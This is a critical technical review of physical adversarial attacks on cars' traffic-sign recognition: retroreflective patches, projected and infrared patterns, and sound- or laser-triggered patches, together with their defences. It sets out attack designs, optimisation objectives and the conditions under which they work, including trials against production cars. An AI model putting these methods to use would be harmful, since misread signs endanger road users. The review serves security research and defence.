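A projector or pulsing lamp has to be near the road during an attack, where somebody may find it. A sticker on the sign needs no equipment, but everyone who passes can see it. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that uses the approaching car's headlights. By day, this Adversarial Retroreflective Patch matches the colour of the part of the sign beneath it. At night, it reflects the headlight beams back towards the car, and the camera records a bright area that changes how the sign looks.

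The 2025 patch is coloured sheeting that hides the surface beneath it, so the formula for a translucent film doesn't apply. It escapes notice only because its colour matches that surface. The idea started with transparent material, when Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues (2023) put clear retroreflectors on stop signs in *Adversarial Retroreflective Patch*. Four months later, in the pilot study *WIP*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) allowed for patches that were either transparent or the colour of the sign, and tested red tape.

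### A beam that returns to the car

A retroreflective surface sends most of the light that hits it back toward the source, within a cone of about 2 to 3 degrees on either side, according to the Nordic textbook *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (Sørensen, 2012). A matt surface scatters light across a half-sphere, which has roughly a thousand times the solid angle of that cone. Retroreflective objects therefore typically look 10 to 1,000 times brighter in headlights than ordinary ones. Manufacturers achieve the effect with tiny glass beads that act as lenses in front of a mirror layer, or with microscopic prisms that reflect the light off three faces at right angles to one another.

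Light reflected back in a cone of 2.5 degrees on either side is about 1.3 metres across after 15 metres. It reaches the camera behind the windscreen, but a pedestrian beside the road sees hardly any of it. Sørensen notes that the returned beam has to be wide enough to include the driver's eyes, since signs are retroreflective for the driver's benefit. The driver, who is the only person who could correct the car's mistake, therefore also sees the patch light up.

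The attacker can't choose a victim, because any car with its headlights on triggers the patch for its own camera. Tsuruoka and colleagues write that the patch affects only the intended vehicle. But their test with a second car, placed behind or beside the first, shows only that the other car's headlights did not disturb the attack, which still succeeded in all the images.

According to the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Sign Retroreflectivity*, genuine signs must also be retroreflective or illuminated so that they show the same shape and a similar colour by day and night. The patch can therefore stand out only if it returns more light than the sign around it, or light of a different colour. The contrast should shrink on a new sign with equally reflective sheeting and grow on an old, faded one. The team compared four patch materials but did not vary the sign material.

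### Measuring, simulating and searching

The design begins with measurements. The team photographed each material in daylight and in headlights, using the kind of camera and lamp that they expected in the target car. In daylight, the brightest of the four red materials had the colour (94, 36, 18). In headlights it came out as (255, 255, 254), which is practically white, probably because the returned beam overexposed the sensor. The size of the change is the straight-line distance between the two colours:

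√((255 − 94)² + (255 − 36)² + (254 − 18)²) ≈ 360

By day, the color distance between the same material and the red of the stop sign was only 29. The team gives a distance of 90, day and night, for an older sticker attack on stop signs. The cheapest material turned yellow rather than white.

Testing thousands of placements on a real sign at night would take too long, so the team next simulated them. Ordinary 3D graphics software can model matt surfaces and mirrors but has no setting for retroreflection, so the team modelled the patch as a mirror that always faces the incoming light. They then adjusted the mirror's strength, tint and roughness until the simulated patch resembled the photographs.

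In the pilot study, the team had assumed that every patch shines white. They compared this assumption with the more realistic model to see whether the model was worth the effort. With the cheapest material, patches designed on the white assumption succeeded in 25 or 40 per cent of simulated cases, depending on the size allowed, while patches designed with the realistic model succeeded in 70 or 90 per cent. With the brightest material, the white assumption is nearly true, and at the larger size it did slightly better than the realistic model, with 100 per cent success against 95.

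The last step is a search for the position and size of the patch. A good patch has to do two opposite things, so the quantity to minimise has two parts:

average of [confidence in the true sign at night − α × confidence in the true sign by day]

The average covers random changes in lighting and camera angle, so that the patch does not depend on one exact view. The weight α sets how much the daytime part counts, and the team found that 1 worked best. With that weight, a placement that leaves the model with a confidence of 0.2 at night and 0.9 by day scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Another placement that lowers the night-time confidence to 0.1, but also reduces the daytime confidence to 0.5, scores −0.4. The search selects the first placement because its score is lower, although the second is more effective at night.

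Tsuruoka and colleagues call the daytime part a "stealth loss", but it measures whether the model still recognises the sign, not whether people notice the patch. To make the patch less noticeable to people, the simulation matches its colour to the part of the sign where the search places it, and a limit on its area keeps it from covering too much.

Zolfi and colleagues could calculate which way to shift each oval on their lens film. That was impossible for the retroreflective patches because the graphics software returns a finished picture without showing how a small shift would have changed it. Designing them therefore required a black-box search, which needs only the model's confidence score for each attempt. The search sorts past attempts into good and bad, estimates which positions and sizes are common in each group, and next tries ones that are common among the good attempts and rare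 among the bad. An attacker can run such a search on a research model, but a patch for a car on sale has to rely on transfer.

### Which models the patches fooled

The table shows how often a patch of the brightest material made a model miss or misread a simulated stop sign. The team ran the search with two limits on the patch's area and compared the results with patches of random size in random places. ARTS and Mapillary are collections of road pictures, from which the team used the American-style signs. GTSRB contains German signs, and COCO is the general collection used to train the models attacked with the lens film.

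| Training data | Model | Smaller limit, optimised | Smaller limit, random | Larger limit, optimised | Larger limit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 1% | 90% | 3% |
| ARTS | YOLOv5 | 100% | 13% | 90% | 8% |
| ARTS | Sign classifier | 100% | 8% | 99% | 5% |
| Mapillary | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| COCO | YOLOv5 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Sign classifier | 100% | 24% | 100% | 19% |

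Random patches rarely worked, so the search clearly contributes. In the tests of translucent strips on the lens, by contrast, almost any wide strip seemed to work. But success depends heavily on the detector's training data. The same type of detector failed on nearly every stop sign when trained on ARTS and on hardly any when trained on Mapillary. Tsuruoka and colleagues suspect that the Mapillary version is harder to fool because it was trained to recognize only two signs, the stop sign and the 65 mph limit, and so had fewer possible wrong labels.

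Some of the numbers fall as the limit on patch size rises, which should not happen, because a search that may use large patches may also use small ones. The drop from 100 to 90 per cent suggests that the search doesn't always find the best placement, and that differences of ten points between settings mean little.

Speed limit signs were easier to attack than stop signs. With the same bright material and the same two limits, the optimised patches succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of simulated cases against every model tested. Against YOLOv5 and the classifier, both trained on ARTS, much smaller patches of the cheapest material were enough. Unlike a stop sign, which has a unique shape and word, one speed limit sign differs from another only in its digits.

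Patches for the speed limit sign also transferred better than those for the stop sign. Between the two detectors trained on ARTS, the speed limit patches kept a success rate of 100 per cent, while the rate for the stop sign patches fell from 90 to 55 per cent. Patches designed on the Faster R-CNN trained on ARTS never hid a stop sign from the one trained on Mapillary.

The target models were not very accurate even on ordinary pictures without a patch. After training on ARTS, YOLOv5 had an mAP@50 of 57 per cent, and the ARTS classifier was right 81 per cent of the time. A carmaker with far more recordings can presumably train better models.

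### Dusk and the position of the camera

To find out how dark it has to be for the patches to work, the team put them on real signs and photographed them every five minutes from late afternoon until after sunset, with the headlights on. The patch on the stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in 41.5 per cent of images at 1,170 lux, the unit for the light falling on a surface. The rate rose to 85.9 per cent at 900 lux, about 20 minutes before sunset, and to 100 per cent at 530 lux. The patch on the speed limit sign succeeded in more than 90 per cent of images even at 4,000 lux.

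Tsuruoka and colleagues conclude that the attack also threatens cars in tunnels, car parks and bad weather. This is reasonable for tunnels, where the light level is about 54 lux. But they put overcast or rainy weather at about 100 lux, which is typical only of an exceptionally dark day. An ordinary overcast sky at noon gives well over 1,000 lux, which was too bright for the patch on the stop sign to work. Dew and frost on a sign may also help the defender on cold and damp nights because, as FHWA explains, they scatter the headlight beam and return much less of it to the car.

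Because the returned beam is narrow, the camera's position also matters. In the standard test, the camera stood beside the headlight, 15 metres from the sign. When the team moved the camera and left the headlight in place, YOLOv5 still missed the patched stop sign in at least 96 per cent of images. But the attack's success rate against the classifier fell to 45 per cent when the camera was 25 centimetres higher, and to zero when it was 50 centimetres higher or 25 centimetres to the left.

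In a real car, the camera sits well above the headlights and to one side of each. This offset matters less from far away, since 50 centimetres makes an angle of 1.9 degrees at 15 metres but only 0.7 degrees at 40 metres. The patch should therefore lose its effect as the car comes closer.

### Approaching the sign at up to 25 km/h

The driving tests largely confirm this for stop signs. The team put a camera in the middle of a Toyota Yaris's dashboard and drove towards the sign from 50 metres away, five times at each of three speeds. They then ran research models on the recordings. The table gives the share of frames in which the model missed or misread the sign.

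| Model, speed | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m | 35–40 m | 40–45 m | 45–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, 5 km/h | 61.7% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 15 km/h | 73.5% | 51.4% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 km/h | 44.5% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier, 5 km/h | 55.6% | 60.9% | 70.1% | 67.1% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 94.9% |
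| Classifier, 15 km/h | 78.2% | 75.9% | 98.3% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Classifier, 25 km/h | 28.0% | 60.8% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

Tsuruoka and colleagues write that beyond 35 metres the attack's success rate stayed above 93 per cent regardless of speed, but at 25 km/h the classifier failed in only 87.2 per cent of frames between 40 and 45 metres and 89.0 per cent between 45 and 50. In their conclusion, they limit the claim to 5 km/h, where the lowest rate was 93.4 per cent. The shortfall at 25 km/h is small, and the patch clearly works at these distances. However, 25 km/h was the highest speed tested and is only half the usual limit in a town. A car at that speed also crosses each five-metre interval in 0.7 seconds, against 3.6 seconds at 5 km/h, so the figures for the higher speed are based on fewer frames.

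A more serious gap is that the table has no row for the same drives past a sign without a patch, and a distant sign at night is hard to recognise anyway. The pilot study shows why this comparison matters. At 7 metres, a small, older detector missed the stop sign in 50 per cent of photographs with the patch and 45 per cent without it. The patch had a real effect at 5 metres, where it raised the misses from 15 to 90 per cent. The newer models recognised every clean sign at 15 metres, but the published driving results don't establish how many they would have recognised at 45 metres.

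On a stop sign, the patch mainly delays recognition, as the ovals on the lens do. At 25 km/h, the classifier was right in 72 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that first recognises the sign at 20 metres has less than half a second before it must brake.

Recognition of the speed limit sign did not recover at close range. YOLOv5 did not read the sign in any frame at any distance or speed, and the classifier failed in at least 96.2 per cent of frames.

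### How natural the signs looked

Tsuruoka and colleagues also tested whether people find the patched signs odd. They recruited 50 participants online and analysed the answers of 37, excluding the rest mainly for failing an attention check. Each participant rated 60 pictures of stop signs on a scale from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural). The signs were either unmodified or carried one of two retroreflective patches or one of two older sticker attacks. The pictures showed signs by day and by night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's view, and from 10, 15 and 20 metres away.

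The patches are far less conspicuous than the older stickers. Unmodified signs received an average score of 1.81, the patch designed against the detector 1.94, and the patch designed against the classifier 2.04, while the stickers received 3.69 and 4.19.

The averages combine day and night, however, and the patches did worse at night. By day, the two patches were rated only 0.02 and 0.09 points worse than the unmodified sign. At night, they were rated about 0.25 and 0.37 points worse. In the driver's view from 20 metres at night, the patch against the classifier scored 2.82, clearly worse than one of the older stickers, which scored 1.94. At that distance, the sticker was nearly invisible in the dark, while the patch still shone.

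A computer screen probably understates the effect at night, since it can't reproduce the glare of a patch many times brighter than its surroundings. The attention check asked participants to identify unnatural elements in a picture of an unmodified sign, so it may have removed people who tend to find ordinary signs suspicious and made all the ratings more favourable. Ratings of a still picture also don't measure whether a driver would notice the patch while passing it, or would still read the sign, which a person can easily do when part of it is overexposed.

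Road authorities are more likely to find the patch than these ratings suggest. FHWA allows them to check whether signs are still bright enough by sending trained inspectors to look at the signs at night, and the inspectors' headlights would trigger the patch. But FHWA sets no interval for such inspections, and authorities may instead measure signs in daylight or replace them on a schedule.

### Trials with two production cars

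The strongest evidence comes from tests on two cars on general sale, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note. The team used a Japanese 30 km/h sign that both cars and one of the team's research detectors could read. Both cars display a speed limit only after passing the sign, so in this test the team counted runs instead of frames. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 km/h from 50 metres away, 20 times without a patch and 20 times with one.

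| Car | Sign recognised, no patch | Sign recognised, with patch | Failures with patch | 95% range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39–78% |
| Nissan e-Note | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 53–89% |

The last column gives the range of true failure rates compatible with so few runs. For the Yaris, 12 failures in 20 runs fit a true rate of 39 per cent about as well as one of 78 per cent. The ranges for the two cars overlap widely, so the trials don't show that the Nissan is easier to fool. They do show that the patch has an effect, because if it had none, a split as uneven as 1 failure without it and 12 with it would occur by chance about once in 4,600 such experiments.

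In the team's documented example for the Yaris, the display kept showing 50 km/h instead of updating. The e-Note misread the sign and showed 60 km/h, twice the real limit. A driver who relied on either display could go too fast, but neither car changed its speed in the trials. The team did not test stop signs on these cars.

Earlier physical attacks on speed limit signs had not fooled any production system. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute their success to the patch acting for as long as the headlights shine on it, so that a system that remembers a sign from a few good frames gets few of them. This is plausible, though they had no access to the software. The low test speed makes it hard to predict what would happen in traffic. The last 50 metres take 36 seconds at 5 km/h but only 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the patch would have to work for a much shorter time, but the system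 would also have fewer frames in which to recover.

### A polarised headlight and a crossed filter

The team first tried PatchCleanser, a certified defence, but it failed to stop the patch. They then designed their own defence, the Dual Polarizer Retroreflection Shield (DPR Shield), which consists of two polarising filters and needs no computing.

Light is a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Light from an ordinary headlight vibrates in all directions across the beam, and a polarising filter lets through only one of them. If this polarised light meets a second filter turned by an angle θ from the first, the share that passes is cos²θ. All of it passes when the filters are parallel, half at 45 degrees, and none at 90 degrees, when the filters are "crossed".

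The shield puts a polarising filter on the headlight and a second one, at right angles to the first, on the camera. A retroreflective patch returns the light with its polarisation nearly intact, so the camera's filter blocks it. A matt surface scatters the light many times in its upper layers, which scrambles the polarisation. Some of that light passes through the filter, so the surface stays visible to the camera.

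Both filters are necessary. In the pilot study, the team had proposed a single filter on the camera, but an ordinary headlight beam is unpolarised and comes back from the patch unpolarised, so one filter dims the patch and the sign equally. When Tsuruoka and colleagues tested a single filter in 2025, the attack on the speed limit sign still succeeded in every image. On the stop sign, the success rate fell to 4 per cent against one type of model but only to 89 per cent against the other, and their text and table are inconsistent about which type had which rate.

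With both filters, the models recognised every clean sign in the test. The success rate of the attack on the stop sign fell from 100 per cent of images to zero against both the detector and the classifier. The success rate of the attack on the speed limit sign fell to zero against the detector, but the attack still succeeded in 25 per cent of images against the classifier.

This failure probably remains because the shield doesn't remove the patch from the picture. The patches on the speed limit sign used glass beads, and such patches looked dark with both filters in place. A dark area hardly matters on a red stop sign but stands out on a white background, where it can act as an ordinary adversarial patch.

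All these tests used a stationary camera 15 metres from the sign, and none included an attacker who knew about the shield. Such an attacker would design the patch for its darkened appearance, but the patch that produced the 25 per cent figure was not designed for that. Tsuruoka and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may be effective even when little light comes back from it, and leave the question to later work.

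### What the filters would do to genuine signs

Most road signs are themselves retroreflective, but the explanation of why clean signs stay visible assumes that their surfaces scatter light like matt paint. In *Optical properties of a retroreflecting sheet*, O'Brien, Faulkner and Edwards (1999) measured a commercial sheet and found that it returned the polarisation of the light "largely unchanged". The shield should therefore darken a genuine sign along with the patch.

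Holtz (2007) relied on this property in *Polarimetric detection of road signs*, a patent application that proposed using polarised headlights to find signs. The system compares a view through a parallel filter with a view through a crossed one and treats whatever is bright only in the parallel view as a likely sign or number plate. *The Glare in the Eyes of Edwin Land*, an article about the founder of Polaroid, rejects one crossed arrangement of headlights and drivers' glasses because traffic signs now preserve polarisation.

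Yet the models recognised every clean sign through the crossed filters. Enough light may have reached the camera at 15 metres for them to do so. Street lighting is unpolarised, so half of it passes the camera's filter. The sign's surface film also scatters some light before it reaches the prisms, and the prisms themselves may turn the polarisation slightly. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not publish measurements of how much darker the signs became, or tests at 40 or 50 metres, where a system should first recognise a stop sign.

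The loss of light would also affect objects other than signs. A perfect filter on the headlight removes half of its output. According to the article on Land, the road and most objects leave 50 to 75 per cent of the light in its original polarisation, so a crossed filter on the camera passes only 25 to 50 per cent of what they reflect. With both filters, the camera would receive about an eighth to a quarter of the light it would otherwise get from a pedestrian in the headlights. Reflectors on bicycles and clothing would dim the most, since many use the same kind of prisms as the patch. A carmaker would have to show that the shield does not cause more missed cyclists than it prevents missed stop signs.

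Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest brighter headlights to compensate, a step the car industry considered once before. In the late 1940s, Chubb's *Use of Polarized Headlights* described an anti-glare system that Polaroid had developed. Its filters absorbed more than half of the light, and cars would have needed about twice the electrical capacity. The driver's filter was aligned with those on the car's own headlights, so it blocked oncoming beams but let the driver's own light return, whereas the shield blocks the car's own light.

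Manufacturers rejected the Polaroid system partly because it would have been useful only once every car had it. With the shield, a manufacturer could protect a single model before other cars have it, because a patch reflects other cars' headlight beams mostly back to those cars. But the manufacturer would have to change the headlights as well as the camera, so a software update couldn't add the shield to cars already on the road.

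## Patches and projections switched on by sound or light

Five designs from 2021 to 2026 let the attacker decide when a pattern acts, unlike a lens film, which interferes at every junction, or a retroreflective patch, which affects every car with its headlights on. SLAP and two infrared attacks shine a pattern onto a real sign, where any passing car with a suitable camera records it until the attacker switches off the light. TPatch and L-HAWK also let the attacker choose which car to affect. They use a printed patch that stays by the road and fools a car only while sound or a laser disturbs that car's camera.

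### A projector aimed at a stop sign

In *SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) used an office projector to hide a stop sign. The projected pattern changes the colours of a real sign and, unlike a phantom, doesn't depict anything. People can see the pattern while the projector is on, but it leaves no trace afterwards.

A projector can only add light to a sign, and red paint reflects little blue or green, so the projector could turn the white lettering bluish but could only change the background to other shades of red. The team projected a range of colours onto a sign, filmed the results and trained a small network to predict what a camera would record. They then used white-box access to the recognition model to find a pattern that lowered its score for "stop sign".

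The table gives the share of frames in which each model missed the sign indoors. Mask R-CNN is a two-stage detector derived from Faster R-CNN.

| Model | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Classifier for German signs | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Classifier for American signs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |

The attack works in dim light but quickly becomes less effective as the surroundings brighten. Lovisotto and colleagues give the light level at sunrise or sunset on a clear day as about 400 lux, so the danger is mostly at dusk or under very dark clouds. Mask R-CNN resisted the attack best, but it took up to 300 milliseconds per picture, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, and would be far too slow to keep up with a car's camera.

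The team compared the projection with an unlit sign, not with one under plain light of the same strength, so glare might explain some of the misses. It can't explain most of them, because the attack's success depends on the pattern as well as the brightness. At 120 lux, the pattern designed for YOLOv3 never fooled the German classifier, and the pattern designed for that classifier fooled YOLOv3 in only 40.5 per cent of frames.

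Patterns designed using the two detectors also made Google's commercial image-recognition service miss the sign in every frame tested at 120 lux, although the team had no access to its model. This test covered only distances up to 6 metres because the service missed most signs farther away even without an attack.

On a private road shortly before sunset, a car using a phone as its camera approached the sign at 10 to 15 km/h. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, both classifiers failed in every frame and both detectors failed in more than 77 per cent. The patterns came from the indoor tests, so an attacker could prepare a set for different light levels in advance. Dipped headlights made no noticeable difference, but the team expects full beams to weaken the attack.

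### Light that only some cameras record

People can't see infrared light, so using it avoids the main disadvantage of a visible projection, but it works only on cameras without an infrared filter. Some carmakers omit the filter because it makes the camera less sensitive at night, but they seldom publish which cameras have one, so nobody outside the industry knows how many cars are vulnerable.

In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at the sign. The waves of laser light are in step, so when they scatter off the sign's slightly rough surface, they reinforce each other at some points and cancel out at others. This produces a pattern of bright and dark dots in the spot, called speckle. The camera's colour filters let some of the infrared light through, and the spot appears purple, magenta or orange in the image.

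The team photographed such spots at several sizes and strengths, used software made for slow-motion video to generate the images in between, and searched for the spot that most reduced the model's confidence in the true sign. The search needs the model's scores but not its weights. An attack counted as a success if the model misread the sign in any way or missed it.

Indoors, the optimised spot fooled every model in the main test every time. Randomly placed spots fooled the models in at most 20 per cent of cases on stop signs, but in 10 to 100 per cent on speed limit signs, depending on the model. One detector failed on the speed limit sign wherever the spot landed, so optimising the spot made no difference there.

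Outdoors, the team drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h and ran sign classifiers on the recordings. By day and by night, the classifiers misread the stop sign in 80 to 100 per cent of frames and the speed limit sign in at least 99 per cent. But the attacker has little control over which wrong label the classifiers output. On the night drives past the speed limit sign, the label matched the one predicted in simulation in at most 31 per cent of frames.

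The attack on stop signs is also fragile. A spot designed for YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked in every trial at that distance and in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Another, designed for 100 lux, lost much of its effect above 230 lux. The daytime drives took place at about 980 lux, with the laser closer to the sign than at night. Sato and colleagues do not expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful laser, which they didn't test for safety reasons. Two of the four cameras they used were automotive, and they had to remove the infrared filter from one of those first.

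Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an infrared lamp and put a printed transparent film in front of it. The material resembles the film that others put on a lens, but here it shapes the light that falls on the sign. Small printed squares block the infrared, and the rest of the sign takes on a reddish tint in the camera's picture. The team models the tint separately for the red, green and blue values:

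value with infrared = value without infrared + red value × ρ

The factor ρ is largest for red. It shrinks as daylight grows stronger because the lamp then adds a smaller share of the total light. For illustration, suppose ρ is 0.5 for red and 0.2 for green and blue. White lettering recorded as (160, 160, 160) would then become (240, 192, 192), a pale pink, while the lettering behind a printed square would stay white.

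Many squares give the attacker more freedom than one round spot, enough to choose which wrong sign the model reads. The search starts with squares in random places, moves some of them at random, and keeps a change only if it lowers

highest score of any other sign − score of the wanted sign

If a classifier scores a stop sign 0.6 for "stop" and 0.1 for "50 km/h", the difference is 0.5. If the scores change to 0.3 and 0.45, the difference becomes −0.15 and the model classifies the sign as a speed limit. Like the laser attack, this search needs only the model's scores.

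In simulation, the team caused 76.4 per cent of German stop signs to be misread as a chosen speed limit in near darkness, 69.2 per cent at 2,000 lux and 1.3 per cent at 5,000 lux. Hiding signs was easier and still worked in 56 to 85 per cent of cases at 5,000 lux. The real attack may work somewhat better than the simulated one, since patterns succeeded every time on photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp, compared with 88 to 94 per cent of the time on simulated versions. But the physical tests stopped at about 1,100 lux, so the evidence for brighter daylight comes only from simulation.

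For the driving tests, a car approached from 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack worked.

| Effect on the model | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a speed limit as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Reads a speed limit as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Reads a stop sign as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Reads any wrong sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Misses the sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

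In the table, attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer succeed more often than attacks aimed at any wrong answer, although the second kind should be easier. The signs and patterns differed from row to row, and the team also mentions slight differences in the car's path and experiments that lasted several hours, so differences of ten points between rows mean little. The team checked that a plain infrared spot left the reading correct, which supports the claim that the pattern matters, but the table includes no drives without a pattern.

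An attacker without access to the model's scores would have to design patterns on another model and rely on them transferring. In simulation, patterns designed on one classifier fooled another in 56 to 77 per cent of cases, and patterns designed on one detector fooled the other in about 93 per cent. A second camera, of a type that developers use for automated driving, recorded nine out of ten patterns well enough for the attack to work.

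### Patches that wait for a blur or a stripe

To single out one car, the attacker has to act on its camera. TPatch, which Zhu and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2023, does this with sound. Some cameras use motion sensors to measure their own shaking and correct the picture for it. Sound of a suitable pitch makes the sensor register shaking that isn't there, and the correction then blurs a picture that would have been sharp. The printed patch is designed to fool the model only when this blur is present.

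For a hiding attack, the main part of the quantity to minimise is

−ln(1 − confidence when blurred) − ln(confidence when sharp)

where "confidence" is the detector's score for the sign that carries the patch. A patch that leaves a confidence of 0.1 in the blurred picture and 0.9 in the sharp one scores 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.21. A patch that lowers the confidence to 0.1 in both pictures scores 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.41, so the search rejects it, although it would hide the sign just as well. For a creating attack, the two conditions swap places. Another term makes the patch look like a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character, so that drivers take it for an ordinary poster or sticker.

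In simulation, TPatch hid objects in 88.4 per cent of cases, created them in 91.9 per cent and altered them in 85.7 per cent. A case counted as a success only if the patch also stayed harmless without the blur. Success rates varied widely. TPatch could almost always make one classifier report a traffic light, but almost never a trolleybus.

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sound with a laser, which reaches much farther. In a camera with a rolling shutter, a pulsed laser lights only some of the rows, creating a coloured stripe across the picture. The patch fools the model when the stripe covers it.

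The look of the stripe depends on the laser's strength and angle, the distance and the daylight. Liu and colleagues therefore improved the patch and the stripe in turns. Real stripes also have ripples and blotches, because laser light scatters inside the lens. Earlier work had imitated this with random noise from a bell curve, which looked quite different from the real thing. The team measured it instead. They averaged several frames with the laser on and several with it off, and took the difference for each colour:

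noise = |average with laser − average without laser|

The table shows how much each step improved the attack in simulation.

| Design method | Hide | Create | Alter (detector) | Alter (classifier) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPatch's method | 10.7% | 0.5% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 15.2% |
| Patch and stripe improved together | 36.9% | 25.1% | 42.8% | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| The same, with measured noise | 97.6% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

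Because the team tested all three methods on stripes with noise, the rise from 41.8 to 94.4 per cent shows that a patch designed for clean stripes usually fails on realistic ones. Zhu and colleagues designed TPatch's method for blur, so these results don't mean it performs poorly at its own task.

### How the two patches did on the road

Both teams scored most of their driving tests by the best run of consecutive frames. If an attack works in 50 frames in a row and fails in the other 250 frames of an approach, its success rate is 100 per cent over the best run of 50 but only 17 per cent over all frames. The best-run measure makes some sense for a system that needs only a short run of detections to accept a sign. It is much less informative for attacks that hide a sign, because the sign may be visible during the rest of the approach.

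Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on a small research vehicle and drove it at 5 km/h. In the best run of 150 frames, TPatch hid the stop sign in every frame and created a false one in 86.4 per cent, averaged over three detectors. When the team tested the same recordings on detectors they had not designed the patch for, the rates were 98.3 and 64.2 per cent. Blur alone hid an unpatched sign in only 3.3 per cent of frames, so the patch caused nearly all of the effect. Without the sound, the patch misled the detectors in only about 1 per cent of frames at speeds of up to 15 km/h.

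Range is TPatch's main weakness. With the sound source at the roadside, both attacks succeeded in at least 98 per cent of the best 50 frames at 5 metres. At 7 metres, the rates were 70 per cent for hiding and 48 per cent for creating. At 50 km/h, a roadside attacker therefore has only about half a second. The source can also be inside the car or in a car close behind, but the attacker then needs to get access to the car or follow it. A camera without this kind of stabilisation would not blur. Both cameras in the tests were phones.

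Liu and colleagues report that L-HAWK reached a success rate of 91.9 per cent at 50 metres, while TPatch reached 59 per cent at 7 metres. The TPatch figure is the average of 70 and 48 per cent, from the greatest distance that Zhu and colleagues tested. At 5 metres, TPatch averaged 99 per cent. L-HAWK's 50 metres is the distance between the laser and the car. The laser lets the attacker stand farther away, but it doesn't increase the distance at which the car misreads the patch. In the driving tests, the patch was never more than 15 metres from the car. In a stationary test, a patch that imitated a stop sign had almost no effect beyond 12 metres because it was too small in the picture.

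For tests at higher speeds, Liu and colleagues reported success as a share of all usable frames, which is easier to interpret. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100 to 84 per cent for hiding, from 85.3 to 52 per cent for creating, and from 69.3 to 32 per cent for altering. The team attributes the decline to the difficulty of keeping a laser on a moving camera. The infrared attacks avoid this problem by lighting a stationary sign. At 50 km/h, the approach lasted only 25 frames, and the false stop sign appeared in 13 of them. The team does not say which 13, so it is unclear whether a system that requires six detections in a row would start tracking the sign.

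L-HAWK's patch also often fails if the stripe is too faint or too bright, and the attack weakened considerably when the laser came from more than 30 degrees to the side. The stationary tests used a dashcam, a webcam, a depth camera and a phone. The stripe was so strong in the phone's images that it hid real signs well but often kept the patch from creating false ones.

### What the researchers proposed against their own attacks

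Adversarial training sharply reduced SLAP's success rate at 120 lux, from 100 to 0.06 per cent on the American classifier and from 99.96 to 20.23 per cent on the German one. Both classifiers lost less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. At 300 lux, however, the attack's success rate on the German classifier fell only from 56.5 to 48.2 per cent. (The 56.5 per cent is higher than the figure in the table above because the paper gives different rates for the same setting in two places.) Lovisotto and colleagues did not design new patterns against the retrained models, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. They also did not test any defence for the detectors.

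The same approach reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more when used against L-HAWK. It cut the attack's average success rate from 94.4 to 41.6 per cent, but also lowered the detector's mAP on ordinary pictures from 45.4 to 34.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues prefer to change the shutter. If the camera exposed its rows in random order, the stripe would break up into scattered lines, and if it started from a random row each time, the stripe would jump from frame to frame. They tested neither idea, and a carmaker would need new sensors or at least a new way to control the existing ones.

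Looking for the patch in advance is not much help. Three published patch detectors found L-HAWK's patch in at least 99 per cent of cases when the stripe was present but in less than 5 per cent when it wasn't. For TPatch, Zhu and colleagues suggest shielding the motion sensor from sound or filtering its signal, but again they didn't test this. They did test compressing, smoothing and otherwise altering the camera's pictures before detection, but changes strong enough to weaken the attack also impaired ordinary detection.

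An infrared filter would stop both infrared attacks but weaken the camera's night vision, so both teams developed software instead. Sato and colleagues check for the false colours of the laser spot and then for the fine grain of speckle. On 150 pictures taken by day, half of them with an attack, the check detected 96 per cent of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 2.7 per cent of the clean signs. On another 150 taken at night, it detected 92 per cent and raised a false alarm on 6.7 per cent. At the night-time rate, it would wrongly flag about three in every 50 genuine signs. The team chose the suspicious colours from its own outdoor experiments with one camera, and another camera would show the laser in different colours. They describe the check as a proof of concept.

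Zimmer and colleagues built a detector that finds infrared patterns on signs using segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. Its F1 score, which is high only when most alarms are correct and most attacks are found, reached up to 99 per cent. Attacks succeeded in 95.2 per cent of cases without any defence, 62 to 68 per cent with three general-purpose defences, and 25.3 per cent with the detector. The classifier's accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.8 to 96.6 per cent with the detector. The comparison combines simulated pictures with photographs from the physical tests, so the detector may not account for the whole difference. Rejecting a sign also leaves the car without a reading.

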